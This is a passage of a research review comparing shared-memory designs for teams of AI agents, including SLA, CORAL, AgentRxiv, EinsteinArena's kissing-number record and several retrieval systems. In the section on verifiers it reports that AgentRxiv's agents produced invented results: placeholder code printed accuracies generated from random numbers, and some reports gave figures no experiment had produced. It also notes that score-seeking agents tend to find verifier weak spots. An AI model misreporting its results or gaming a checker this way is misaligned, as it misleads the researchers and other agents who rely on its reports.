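| Full SLA | 1,192 | 1,170 | 18.78 |
| Advisor without a summary | 1,198 | 1,189 | 16.86 |
| Workers able to read everything | 1,203 | 1,175 | 16.79 |
| Workers without assignments | 1,195 | 1,182 | 16.54 |

Every change made the average worse, including when the same changes were tested from a later point in the XML run. The evidence is stronger for the XML library, where full SLA led by about 2 points and the standard deviations were all below 1. On the kernel, some differences were only 3 to 5 cycles. Full SLA's results from the second starting point had a standard deviation of 14 cycles, so a 5-cycle lead there is weak evidence of a real difference.

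In one logged round, the Advisor proposed three different experiments, but the controlling program withheld them, so the Workers had no assignments. All three Workers then added code to decode special characters in XML text to the same starting program, and none raised the program's score. The same overlap occurred in the other two runs of that version.

These Workers could not read one another's files, so shared notes did not cause the duplication. Copies of one model given the same program and task tend to make the same choice. CORAL's agents are prone to this too, because the shared folders let them start from the same best program.

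When the Advisor assigned the work, one Worker's result could help another. In a full SLA run, one Worker improved how the library handled names and raised the score to 18.99. The Advisor told a second Worker to build on that change and gave the others different parts of the library. The second Worker reached 19.64.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the version with unrestricted reading for the full billion tokens. It finished at 1,336 cycles, 224 worse than the full system's average and about level with CORAL. Over 100 million tokens, the same change had added only 5 to 11 cycles. They suggest that the harm from unfocused contexts compounds over time.

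That explanation is plausible, but the short and long tests differ in more than length. The short tests began with a good program that full SLA had already produced, so unrestricted reading could not affect the early choice of design. The long test was also run only once. If this version varies as much from run to run as CORAL does, luck could account for much of the 224 cycles.

### Rankings that reverse with a larger budget

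The systems' ranking sometimes depended on when the test stopped, most clearly on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of large software projects such as rewriting a program in another language. On all four projects, SLA trailed the best rival at 175 million tokens but led at 700 million.

| Project | SLA at 175 million | Best rival at 175 million | SLA at 700 million | Best rival at 700 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
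| XML library in assembly | 18.82 | 19.67 | 31.33 | 24.58 |
| Git in Zig | 20.42 | 24.32 | 28.84 | 27.98 |
| Dart in Haskell | 15.43 | 26.70 | 45.27 | 38.59 |
| Lua compiler | 80.22 | 82.97 | 96.15 | 90.66 |

SLA's best rival was CORAL on the Lua compiler and SwarmResearch on the other three projects. At the earlier point, CORAL was ahead of SLA on Dart and Lua. A researcher who stopped there would have had some reason to prefer free use of shared folders to assigned experiments.

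Each of these scores comes from one run with three Workers. Zhang and colleagues also ran SLA with one, seven and fifteen Workers, and those runs make the reversal look less consistent. On the Dart project, SLA's final scores were 14.8 with one Worker, 45.2 with three, 18.1 with seven and 38.1 with fifteen, and only the run with three beat SwarmResearch. Either the score rises and falls irregularly as Workers are added, or single runs on this project vary a lot.

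Of the 16 SLA runs (four team sizes on each of four projects), four were ahead of the best rival at 175 million tokens and ten were ahead at 700 million. SLA therefore tended to gain on its rivals with a larger budget, but a different set of runs might not have shown a clean reversal on every project.

SLA did not always start slowly. On Anthropic's kernel task, it led both at a quarter of the budget and at the end. CORAL, however, overtook EvoX on that task with Claude Opus 4.8. At 250 million tokens, EvoX was ahead with 1,174 cycles to CORAL's 1,205, but CORAL finished with 23 fewer cycles than EvoX.

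A short test of a shared store may miss both its benefits and its harms. Useful results need time to accumulate before later agents can draw on them. As the history grows, it also takes longer to read and gives agents more chances to follow or repeat an old idea.

### Open folders or no shared store

SLA has a shared store, since the controlling program keeps results from every Worker and the Advisor uses them to direct the others. SLA restricts who reads the history and who decides what to do next. Zhang and colleagues ran no tests without the saved results, so they do not show that agents work better without shared memory, or measure how much the saved results helped.

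CORAL's failures also have different causes. The idle agents were continuing old conversations, and nothing suggests that the shared folders made them stop. Agents duplicated features because they chose their next steps separately. A simple program that let only one agent reserve each feature might have prevented the second overlap while leaving all the folders open.

Of the parts of CORAL's design, unrestricted reading has the strongest evidence against it, mainly from the XML continuations and the full-length kernel run. Liu's agents did better with the full record than with notes, but that record covered only a few short lives, all under the same rules. A Worker running one narrow experiment has less use for hundreds of other attempts.

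Restricting what Workers read may also make old findings harder to recover. The agent that recovered the Lua feature did so because it could search old notes on its own initiative. In SLA, such a finding would reach a Worker only if the controlling program put it in the summary and the Advisor acted on it. The summary emphasizes recent attempts, so an old improvement that had dropped out of the best program might stay lost.

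The experiments also don't test how much SLA gains from discarding conversations, its most distinctive feature, because every version in the ablations started its agents with an empty context, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Running CORAL with the same folders but a fresh conversation at every restart would help measure the gain. Adding an Advisor to CORAL would show whether open folders still do harm once agents have separate assignments.

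On Anthropic's kernel task, one SLA Worker reached 1,109 cycles after a billion tokens, three reached 1,112 on average, and fifteen reached 1,107. Going from one Worker to fifteen cut the time from 98 hours to 15 but hardly changed the result, so at least in SLA, a team's advantage on this task was speed. CORAL compared one agent with four over the same amount of time, so some of the team's 247-cycle gain probably came from the extra work that four agents can do in the same few hours.

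## Agents that publish results to one another: AgentRxiv and EinsteinArena

AgentRxiv and EinsteinArena let agents in separate runs publish results to one another. CORAL's agents also shared their attempts, in a folder, but one program started them all and they worked on one problem until the run ended. AgentRxiv stores written reports, which other agents can read as soon as their authors upload them. EinsteinArena stores solutions to mathematical problems, and a verifier scores each one.

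### Forty reports on one benchmark

Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, built a server where agents upload research reports and search for earlier ones. The agents work in "laboratories", groups with roles such as PhD student, postdoc and software engineer. A laboratory produces one report after another, each in four steps:

1. Read. The agents retrieve five earlier reports from AgentRxiv and five papers from arXiv, the public preprint server. AgentRxiv ranks reports by how similar their text is in meaning to the search query.
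2. Experiment. They propose a method, write the code and test it.
3. Write. They draft a report in the form of a scientific paper. A language model scores the drafts, and the best one goes forward.
4. Upload. Every laboratory connected to the server can now retrieve the report.

Schmidgall and Moor set the goal of finding better ways to prompt a model to raise its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The laboratory ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, and a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, answered the problems. Both models are now old, so the differences between conditions matter more than the scores.

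GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems with a plain prompt. Over 40 reports, the laboratory's best result rose to 78.2%, or 40 more problems. The best method, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, has the model reason through each problem in several ways and combines the results according to the model's confidence in them. Some methods, such as Meta-Mirror Prompting 2, were clearly revisions of earlier ones, and others combined ideas from several reports. Schmidgall and Moor judge that the better methods were mostly variations on techniques people had already published.

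### Laboratories without earlier reports

Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the procedure with laboratories that could search arXiv but not AgentRxiv. These laboratories' best scores levelled off at 73.4–73.8%, with little progress after about the tenth report. Three further runs with access to AgentRxiv averaged 77.4%, so the 78.2% was not a fluke. Access to earlier reports raised the best score by about 4 points.

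Laboratories with and without the store had the same number of reports in which to find a good method, so this comparison comes close to controlling for the number of attempts, which the XferAgent and forum experiments did not do. It includes only a few runs, but the gap between the two groups is much larger than the differences within either.

Luck may also account for part of each of these scores, as with Synergy's best pass. The laboratories tested every method on the same 500 problems, and the reported result is the best score. If a laboratory tested 40 methods that were no better than the plain prompt, each with a 70.2% chance of solving any problem, the best score would average about 74.6%. The laboratories without access did no better than that, so they may have found nothing that beats a plain prompt.

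The calculation probably overstates the luck, because all the methods faced the same problems and bugs made many experiments fail outright. Luck of this kind also can't explain the gap between the two groups, since both reported their best score. But agents in the laboratories with access could also read which methods had scored well on the test problems and refine them further, so some of the 4 points may come from fitting this particular set. Testing the methods on a second set of mathematics problems, which no laboratory had used, would have shown how much.

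### Other benchmarks and other models

Schmidgall and Moor tested the winning method on three benchmarks that had not been used to choose it: MedQA (medical licensing questions), MMLU-Pro (reasoning questions in 14 fields) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). They also tried it with five models, including GPT-4o mini. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, plain prompt | GPT-4o mini, new method | Average of five models, plain prompt | Average of five models, new method |
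|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 70.2 | 78.2 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| MedQA | 74.9 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.1 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.4 | 38.9 | 52.2 | 51.6 |

The gains on MedQA and MMLU-Pro are good evidence that the method helps on problems other than those used to select it. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o mini's gain amounts to only five of the 198 questions, and the average across five models fell slightly.

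The result on MATH-500 itself is less encouraging, with an average gain of just 1 point across the five models. If GPT-4o mini gained 8 points, as it had in the first test, the other four models' scores must have fallen on average. But GPT-4o mini may not have gained that much in the second test, because its average gain over the four benchmarks was 3.8 points, compared with 6.2 in the first.

The method also uses more computation than a plain prompt because the model reasons through each problem several times. A fairer baseline would let the model answer each problem equally often and take the most common answer. These tests also evaluate only the method. They don't show whether the 40 reports themselves were worth keeping, because no laboratory used them to start work on a different problem.

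### Three laboratories at once

In another experiment, three laboratories worked at the same time and could read one another's reports as they appeared. Their best scores averaged 78.7%, and the highest was 79.8%. Schmidgall and Moor compare the 79.8% with the original laboratory's 78.2%, but the higher score is the best of 120 reports and the lower is the best of 40.

The three further runs with access make a better comparison because each laboratory built only on its own reports, and three such laboratories would have cost about as much as the three that shared. These runs averaged 77.4%, so reading other laboratories' work added 1.3 points, or six or seven problems, which could easily be chance. Most of the store's benefit seems to come from a laboratory's access to its own past work.

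Sharing appeared to save time. The parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven reports, while the original laboratory needed 23. If the seven are counted per laboratory, the three had written about 21 reports between them by then, so they saved hours but not effort. The parallel experiment cost $279.60, compared with $92.00 for the original laboratory. Some of the money was spent on near-identical experiments, because a laboratory can't see what another is testing until the report appears.

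### How EinsteinArena works

EinsteinArena opened on 19 March 2026 as a public site where anyone's agents can work on unsolved mathematical problems. Together AI, the company that runs the site, describes it in a blog post, *EinsteinArena* (2026). For each problem, agents can read the exact statement and the verifier's code, submit solutions to a public leaderboard, download earlier solutions and discuss the problem in a forum. The agents belong to different people and run on different models, and nobody assigns them work.

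The best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in a plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, nobody knows the exact value, so mathematicians try to raise the lower bound by finding arrangements with more spheres. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, found one with 592. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve then reached 593 in May 2025.

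An arrangement is either valid or not, which would give agents little to work with. The verifier therefore measures how far an invalid arrangement is from being valid. If every sphere has radius 1, the centres $x_i$ of the outer spheres lie at distance 2 from the middle, and two spheres overlap when their centres are less than 2 apart. The score is the total overlap,

$$C = \sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\; 2 - \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert\bigr),$$

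and a valid arrangement has C = 0. An agent with a nearly valid arrangement can post it, and another agent can try to remove what overlap remains.

### From 593 to 604

The work went as follows.

1. The problem first asked for 594 spheres. Agents made small improvements but could not remove all the overlap.
2. On 8 April, an agent named alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement with a different structure and a far better score. Its spheres still overlapped slightly.
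3. Several agents, including CHRONOS, KawaiiCorgi and alpha_omega_agents itself, refined this arrangement and took turns at the top of the leaderboard. One useful tool was LSQR, a standard method for solving large systems of equations approximately. It helped cut the overlap from about $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-50}$.
4. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, too few to measure such small overlaps. Together AI's staff improved the verifier overnight, and it now works to 80 digits.
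5. Agents noticed that many coordinates were almost whole numbers and rounded them, for instance from 1.9999 to 2. A submission from KawaiiCorgi brought the overlap to exactly zero.
6. By 11 April, the agents had an exact arrangement of 604 spheres.

In the exact version, two outer spheres don't overlap if the inner product of their centres (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) is at most 2. The arrangement has a core of 496 centres, which also appears in the versions with 594 to 600 spheres. Sixteen of these centres have one nonzero coordinate, which is ±2 and is among the first eight. The other 480 have four coordinates equal to ±1, at most one of which is among the last three coordinates.

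The remaining 108 centres use three perpendicular directions within the last three coordinates, tilted so that no component of any direction exceeds 2/3. Of these centres, 96 have two coordinates of ±1 among the first eight, plus a step of length √2 along one tilted direction. Their inner product with a core centre that uses one of the last three coordinates is at most 1 + √2 × 2/3, or about 1.94, so the spheres don't overlap. If the directions followed the coordinate axes, the inner product could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and some spheres would overlap. The last 12 centres lie within the last three coordinates, where they form an optimal three-dimensional arrangement.

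A description like this is more useful to other people than a file of coordinates. *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in R^12* (Takhanov, 2026) calls the 604-sphere record a particularly attractive example of machine-generated data becoming a construction that others can analyse and reuse. Takhanov had to work out such a construction separately for a record in 12 dimensions, which had first appeared only as a coordinate file.

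### What the agents borrowed

The agents mainly borrowed coordinates. After the leap on 8 April, submissions kept the same pattern of 17,088 pairs of spheres at or near contact, and each had less overlap than the one before. The site doesn't record which solution an agent started from, so its developers inferred the family tree by comparing 140 numerical features of each submission. They linked solutions by different agents when their similarity passed a cutoff chosen by hand. This method can misclassify similar but independent discoveries as borrowing. Here the borrowing is hard to doubt, because the submissions share so many contacts and followed one another within days.

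It is less clear how much the other agents helped alpha_omega_agents. Together AI credits this agent alone with the new structure, which was the decisive step. The forum may have helped by showing which approaches had stalled, or the agent may have found the structure without reading the forum. Since alpha_omega_agents also took part in the refinement, it might have finished alone, though probably more slowly.

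People also contributed to some of the results. On another problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, the agent ClaudeExplorer worked with a student who made suggestions and left the coding to Claude. The task is to find a function, described by its values on many short intervals, that makes a particular ratio as large as possible. Earlier AI systems had used 50,000 intervals. One of Together AI's agents doubled that number, four other agents improved the result in turn, and ClaudeExplorer then used 400,000 intervals to reach a ratio of 0.962643.

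### Twelve records

Together AI counted 11 record results by 11 April, and the number had risen to 12 by May. Most were much smaller advances than the kissing number. Together AI's *EinsteinArena new SOTA*, an early list of results, includes these four, where lower is better in every case:

| Problem | Previous best | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap | 0.380876 | 0.380871 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.50286290 | 1.50286286 |
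| Third autocorrelation inequality | 1.455643 | 1.454555 |
| Largest to smallest distance among 16 points (squared ratio) | 12.889266 | 12.889230 |

Any valid improvement is new mathematics, but a change in the eighth digit may take only more computing time and a finer grid.

The Erdős result also does not support the idea that sharing helps. The company's own agents set that record. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 constructions and opened 37 discussion threads on the problem without beating it.

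The second autocorrelation record beats AlphaEvolve's published solution, at 0.9610, by about 0.0016. But it beats the 0.96258 that another system, ImprovEvolve, had already reported by only about 0.00006. ImprovEvolve's solution was not public, so agents on the site could not check it or build on it.

The kissing-number record has lasted better. In September 2026, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) still listed 604 as the latest bound in dimension 11. Later that month, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported that a multi-agent research system had found new bounds in 19 dimensions, but not in dimension 11. It also mentions that The Station, another multi-agent environment, has produced exact arrangements of 604 spheres. These came after the EinsteinArena record, so they may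 not be an independent discovery.

Records in some other dimensions rose quickly over the same period. Takhanov and Yun raised the bound in dimension 25 to 197,058. By the end of September, the public record was 197,579, and Yang and colleagues' system added one more sphere by shifting a layer of that arrangement. Here, people and agents built on one another's exact results without sharing a platform.

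### Which is better evidence for a shared store

EinsteinArena produced the more important result, but AgentRxiv gives better evidence that a shared store improved the results. EinsteinArena had no comparison group of agents that worked on the same problem without seeing one another's solutions. AlphaEvolve's 593 is not a suitable comparison, because it came from an older system with different models and a different amount of computation. The increase to 604 may be due as much to newer models, or to the number of agents that tried, as to the forum and the downloads.

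A controlled experiment would split the agents into two groups with equal budgets. Both groups would have the verifier and the 593-sphere arrangement, but only one group could see other agents' posts and solutions. Researchers would have to repeat this on many problems, since a single breakthrough can come from luck. They could also test the later stage alone by giving isolated agents the arrangement of 8 April and timing how long each takes to remove the overlap. Without such a test, the refinement shows that agents can continue one another's work, but not that they needed one another's work to make progress.

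AgentRxiv includes the comparison, but its outcome is much less interesting because its laboratories improved a weak model's score on a benchmark that stronger models had largely solved. The two systems also store different things, so AgentRxiv's gain of 4 points cannot be used to estimate how much EinsteinArena's agents gained from sharing.

### What a verifier does for a store

AgentRxiv had serious trouble with invented results. When code crashed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method and left a placeholder. The program then sometimes printed a realistic accuracy generated from random numbers. Some reports gave results that no experiment had produced. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the scoring of drafts made this worse, because reports of higher accuracy were likely to score better.

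People checked the code and output behind every accuracy figure that Schmidgall and Moor published, but this did not necessarily protect the agents from false results. Other laboratories could access each report as soon as it was uploaded, and the search ranked reports by topic, regardless of whether their results were real. An agent could therefore spend its next experiment improving a method that had never worked. False records are a problem for any store without a verifier. In AgentRxiv, a program could have partly addressed this by rerunning each method on MATH-500 and attaching the measured score to the report.

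An agent on EinsteinArena can use another agent's solution without trusting that agent, because it can run the verifier itself. The leaderboard shows which solution is the best starting point. Because attempts are scored, the store can also keep failed ones that are useful. For example, the arrangement of 8 April was invalid, and a store that accepted only finished solutions would have rejected it.

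However, the verifier checks only solutions, not forum posts that explain why an approach failed or claim that a method cannot produce better results. Agents must judge those posts for themselves, as they would in AgentRxiv. The leaderboard may also lead agents to pursue quick gains and avoid approaches that score badly at first. To discourage trivial changes, Together AI requires a minimum improvement before a solution can take first place.

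Verifiers can also be wrong, and agents that try hard to raise a score are likely to find their weak points. The developers had to correct numerical errors in several verifiers, and passing some of them still doesn't prove that a solution is valid. In a problem related to the distribution of prime numbers, a solution must satisfy a condition at every number from 1 upwards, but the verifier tests only 10 million random points within a limited range. A solution that breaks the condition at an untested point could pass, reach the top of the leaderboard and become the starting point for other agents. The 604-sphere arrangement doesn't carry this risk, because anyone can check its inner products exactly.

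## Retrieving a team's past work: LLMA-Mem, CoMem and Multi-Agent Transactive Memory

An agent on EinsteinArena can find the best solution so far at the top of a leaderboard. Most stores have no such ranking, and many are too large for an agent to read; one of the two in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* holds 86,833 excerpts from agents' records. Stores like this depend on retrieval, a search step that picks a few entries for the current task and copies them into the agent's context. Poorly chosen entries can make an agent perform worse than it would with no store.

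### How a search picks entries

Most systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns each entry into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system does the same with a description of the new task, q, and compares it with each entry, m, by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\text{sim}(q,m) = \frac{v(q)\cdot v(m)}{\lVert v(q)\rVert\,\lVert v(m)\rVert}$$

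The closer the value is to 1, the closer the two texts are in meaning. The agent gets the top few entries.

An entry can be similar to a search query without being useful for the task. In the invented example of the export program, an agent auditing invoices needs the note about `row_cap`, but a search for "invoice audit" may rank notes about other invoices higher, even if they never mention the setting. Developers therefore add other criteria. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, checks whether an entry's scope fits the task before it compares meanings. This worked better than similarity alone on the web-browsing benchmark Mind2Web.

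Three more systems add their own criteria: LLMA-Mem, from *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026); *G-Memory* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025); and *CoMem* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The table compares them with MATM, the system from *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*.

| System | What an agent gets | How the system chooses it | Whose entries an agent can read |
|---|---|---|---|
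| LLMA-Mem | Three strategies or past episodes | Similarity plus past success | Its own, the team's or a mix, depending on the version |
| G-Memory | General insights and trimmed dialogues | Similarity, links between past tasks and a model's judgement | The whole team's, filtered by role |
| CoMem | A few private and a few shared insights | Similarity, with near-duplicates removed from the shared ones | Its own, plus a pool of proven insights |
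| MATM | One excerpt of up to five steps | Similarity to the agent's current situation, sometimes with a learned ranking | Everyone's |

All four return short texts, which worked better than full records in one test. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) reports results on 134 text-based household tasks from ALFWorld. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 72.4% of them with no memory but only 20.1% when it could read full records of past successes. A 72-billion-parameter version fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. With a method that supplied short scripts, both models did slightly better than with no memory. The full records described work that had succeeded, so the harm came from irrelevant content rather than false content.

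### LLMA-Mem: private and shared versions

LLMA-Mem keeps three kinds of memory for a team of agents. Episodes describe past tasks and the lessons from them. Procedures are strategies that a model distils from groups of similar successful episodes, by default after every five tasks. Transactive memory, named after a psychological term for a group's knowledge of who knows what, tracks which agents and teams have done well at which tasks.

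The system searches procedures first, then episodes if no procedure fits. It ranks entries by similarity plus importance, which is the success rate for a procedure and the task score for an episode. In one procedure, the first agent creates the code file before anyone starts planning, because the others can't edit a file that doesn't exist. This procedure had 24 successes and 22 failures, a 52% success rate. That rate would be more informative if compared with the team's success rate without the procedure, but the ranking doesn't include this comparison.

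LLMA-Mem's memory can be private to each agent, shared by the whole team, or hybrid, with private episodes and shared procedures. Wu and colleagues tested the system with four models on MultiAgentBench, using 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. Each task gets one score for the result and another for how well the agents coordinated. The lifetime average of the two scores was higher with LLMA-Mem than with no memory in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and field. The mean change was a gain of 1.5 points.

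These main results come from experiments with private memories, so they don't show whether sharing helps. Wu and colleagues compared the three arrangements only on coding, with Qwen3-32B.

| Arrangement | Task score | Coordination score | Lifetime average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.24 | 44.23 | 48.01 |
| Private | 49.68 | 46.69 | 49.43 |
| Shared | 46.79 | 45.96 | 48.62 |
| Hybrid | 46.52 | 40.32 | 46.92 |

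Private memory did best, and the task score was lower with shared memory than with none. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents with different roles need different lessons, so an agent that fixes bugs gains little from a lesson written by one that divides up the work. That is plausible, but the differences are small and come from one model in one field. MARBLE, the benchmark's own memory system, also includes a shared memory, and its lifetime average was lower than the average with no memory in 7 of the 12 combinations.

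In four of the 12 combinations, LLMA-Mem raised the task score but lowered the coordination score. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 on research, the task score rose from 75.1 to 77.6 while coordination fell from 79.0 to 74.1. The other three cases all used Qwen3-Next-80B, one in each field. The two largest gains in the lifetime average, 5.9 and 3.2 points, came from higher coordination scores, a rating of how well the agents communicated. In both of those combinations, coordination rose by 7 to 10 points while the task score fell slightly.

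The lifetime average is also a poor measure of accumulation. It takes the average score $S_i$ up to each task t, then averages those averages over all T tasks:

$$\text{AAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} S_i\right)$$

Almost every inner average includes the early tasks, but very few include the late ones. With 100 tasks, the first 50 therefore get 84% of the weight, even though a memory store can help least at the start.

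This probably explains the one combination in which LLMA-Mem scored lower than having no memory. With Qwen3-Next-80B on research, the task score rose by 10.7 points and coordination fell by 1.9, so the plain average of the two rose by 4.4. The lifetime average still fell by 0.6. Wu and colleagues blame the drop in coordination, but judging by these figures, the gains seem to have come late in the sequence. An accumulating store should produce late gains, so the lifetime average may have made the most encouraging result look like a failure.

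Wu and colleagues also report that LLMA-Mem cut token use by up to 171.7% compared with two other memory systems. A cut can't exceed 100%, so they presumably mean that one of those systems used 171.7% more tokens than LLMA-Mem, which would make the cut about 63%.

### Teams of one to seven

Wu and colleagues then ran LLMA-Mem with teams of different sizes on 16 research tasks. The table gives the lifetime averages.

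| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 |

They conclude that larger teams don't always do better over time, and that a smaller team can beat a larger one when memory helps it reuse experience. The table supports the first claim in three places, where adding two agents lowered the score by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 points. But differences that small on 16 tasks could easily be chance, and the largest team did best with three of the four models. The second claim has less support because every team in this test had memory, so the results don't show that memory allowed a smaller team to win.

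Token use is a better argument for small teams. Going from one Claude agent to seven increased token use from about 54,000 to about 344,000 per task, but raised the task score only from 77.1 to 78.2. With three of the four models, most of the larger team's advantage was in the coordination score, which the benchmark gives even to an agent working alone.

An experiment in *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) shows more directly how adding agents can substitute for time. It extended ExpeL, the earlier system that retrieves past records and insights, so that ten agents could share both. The ten agents reached a 62% success rate after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. Both cases took 500 questions in total, so sharing saved time but did not make each question more instructive.

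### G-Memory's three levels

G-Memory stores a team's history at three levels, each a graph (a set of items with links between them). The lowest level holds dialogues, with links showing which message prompted which. The middle level records each past task with its outcome and links to related tasks. The top level holds general insights, each linked to the tasks that support it.

A search starts at the middle level, where it finds the one or two past tasks most similar to the new one and adds their immediate neighbours. It then moves up to collect the insights those tasks support, and down to their dialogues. A language model picks the most relevant dialogues and trims them. Each agent then gets a selection suited to its role.

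In one case, a team had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. The search found an earlier task about putting a clean egg in a microwave. One agent had tried to put the egg in before cleaning it, and another had intervened. Both tasks require cleaning the object before putting it in place.

With GPT-4o-mini, teams did better with G-Memory than without memory in all 15 combinations of five benchmarks and three multi-agent frameworks. One framework was DyLAN, in which several agents debate and another ranks their contributions. On PDDL, a set of planning games that agents play in a formal language, G-Memory raised the DyLAN team's average progress towards the goal from 11.62% to 18.95%.

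In tests with another model, dialogues alone did better than insights alone on the planning games but worse on checking factual claims. Using both worked best. Raising the number of similar tasks retrieved to five cut the ALFWorld score by 7.7 points with AutoGen, another of the frameworks.

### CoMem and the stores that did worse than none

Yu and colleagues reran G-Memory and got much worse results. Their own system, CoMem, gives each agent a private store and the team a shared pool. After each task, agents write short insights into their private stores. An insight moves to the pool once agents have used it in at least three tasks with an average score no lower than the running average. The system deletes private insights that go unused for several tasks in a row, and shared ones whose ratings stay too low.

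The table shows the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four team frameworks.

| Framework | ALFWorld: no memory | ALFWorld: G-Memory | ALFWorld: CoMem | PDDL: no memory | PDDL: G-Memory | PDDL: CoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 79.10 | 72.39 | 88.81 | 69.52 | 72.05 | 74.44 |
| DyLAN | 80.60 | 71.64 | 87.31 | 67.78 | 59.53 | 69.50 |
| MacNet | 79.85 | 84.33 | 89.55 | 60.78 | 57.08 | 70.19 |
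| CARD | 84.33 | 91.04 | 90.30 | 70.01 | 56.62 | 72.74 |

CoMem outscored the no-memory baseline in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 4.7 on PDDL. G-Memory scored below the baseline in five of the eight. With DyLAN on PDDL, it scored 59.53, compared with 67.78 without memory, although its developers had reported a gain with the same framework and benchmark. Yu and colleagues also tested five other memory methods. On PDDL, these five and G-Memory scored below the baseline in 19 of 24 comparisons.

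Yu and colleagues attribute this to two processes they call "memory pollution". Unproven and low-quality entries pile up in the shared store until they crowd out the good ones, and agents with different roles lose their specialities as they keep reading one another's lessons.

Yu and colleagues have an interest in this result, because a poor showing for G-Memory strengthens the case for CoMem. The G-Memory paper shows the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini, the six rival methods Zhang and colleagues tested scored below no memory in 34 of 90 comparisons, while G-Memory never did. Developers usually tune their own system more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Yu and colleagues chose two of CoMem's settings by trying several values on the benchmarks themselves. On PDDL with AutoGen, CoMem also scored below no memory in four of the 11 combinations they tried, and the reported 74.44 is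 the best of the 11.

Other groups that tested G-Memory got better results, although they too were promoting systems of their own. *MemCompiler* (2026) tested it with several models on four benchmarks. G-Memory beat having no memory in 11 of 16 comparisons, lost in four and tied in one. On ALFWorld, it raised GPT-5.2's score from 70.9% to 86.6% but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 92.5% to 90.3%. With one vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it cut success by more than half on both benchmarks. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCo*, found that agents using G-Memory did better on ALFWorld than agents that kept isolated memories. G-Memory's effect evidently depends a great deal on the model and the task, so a single bad score is weak evidence against its design.

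### Whether noise explains the losses

Yu and colleagues never measured pollution directly, for instance by checking whether scores fall as a store fills up. Their ablation results are also hard to explain by pollution. With AutoGen on PDDL, agents that had only private stores scored 62.41, well below the 69.52 they scored with no memory. With DyLAN, private stores scored 59.17 against 67.78. Other agents can't pollute a private store, so something else must have lowered these scores. Agents with only the shared pool did somewhat better than those with only private stores, at 65.10 and 67.22.

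*Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) partly tests the idea that unfiltered entries accumulate and do harm. Over 100 ALFWorld tasks, agents with any of the tested memory policies completed 9 to 12 more tasks on average than agents without memory. Agents that kept every entry completed as many tasks as those using a learned rule that pruned the store to half the size. The two also tied over 200 tasks, where the pruned store was a quarter of the size. Pruning saved space, but keeping every entry had not yet reduced the number of tasks completed.

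Poor timing is another possible cause. G-Memory and CoMem retrieve entries at the start of a task, and advice that suits the first step may be useless by the twentieth. *MemCompiler* tested this on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-14B. Agents succeeded 46.3% of the time with no memory and 35.0% of the time when they received past successes at the start. Success rose to 82.2% when a second model used the same material to give advice suited to each step. The second model's special training probably accounts for part of that gain, but the quality of the stored material can't explain the gap between the two memory results, since both used the same material.

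### Multi-Agent Transactive Memory: an excerpt for the current situation

MATM retrieves past work during a task. It cuts records of successful attempts into overlapping excerpts of up to five steps and indexes each one by the situation just before it: the task, the previous five steps and what the agent could see. A later agent in a similar situation gets the steps that came next. At each step, a separate language-model call determines whether to run a new search.

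Similarity search finds 20 candidate excerpts, and in some versions a learned ranking then picks the best one. To train the ranking, the experimenters took agents partway through a task, gave them different excerpts, and recorded which excerpts changed the outcome. The ranking also uses the benchmark scores of the model that produced each excerpt.

The experimenters divided the tasks among 34 language models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Opus 4.6. They repeated this five times with different allocations and averaged the results.

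| Condition | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld steps | WebArena success | WebArena steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 47.1% | 11.8 | 18.2% | 22.0 |
| Similarity search | 55.1% | 11.2 | 20.5% | 20.3 |
| Best learned ranking | 64.3% | 10.3 | 20.5% | 19.9 |

The store contained nothing from the test tasks, and each agent had one attempt per task, so neither copied answers nor extra attempts can explain the gains. The ALFWorld result is among the larger held-out gains for a shared store. On WebArena, the set of tasks on simulated websites, the gain is two tasks out of 88.

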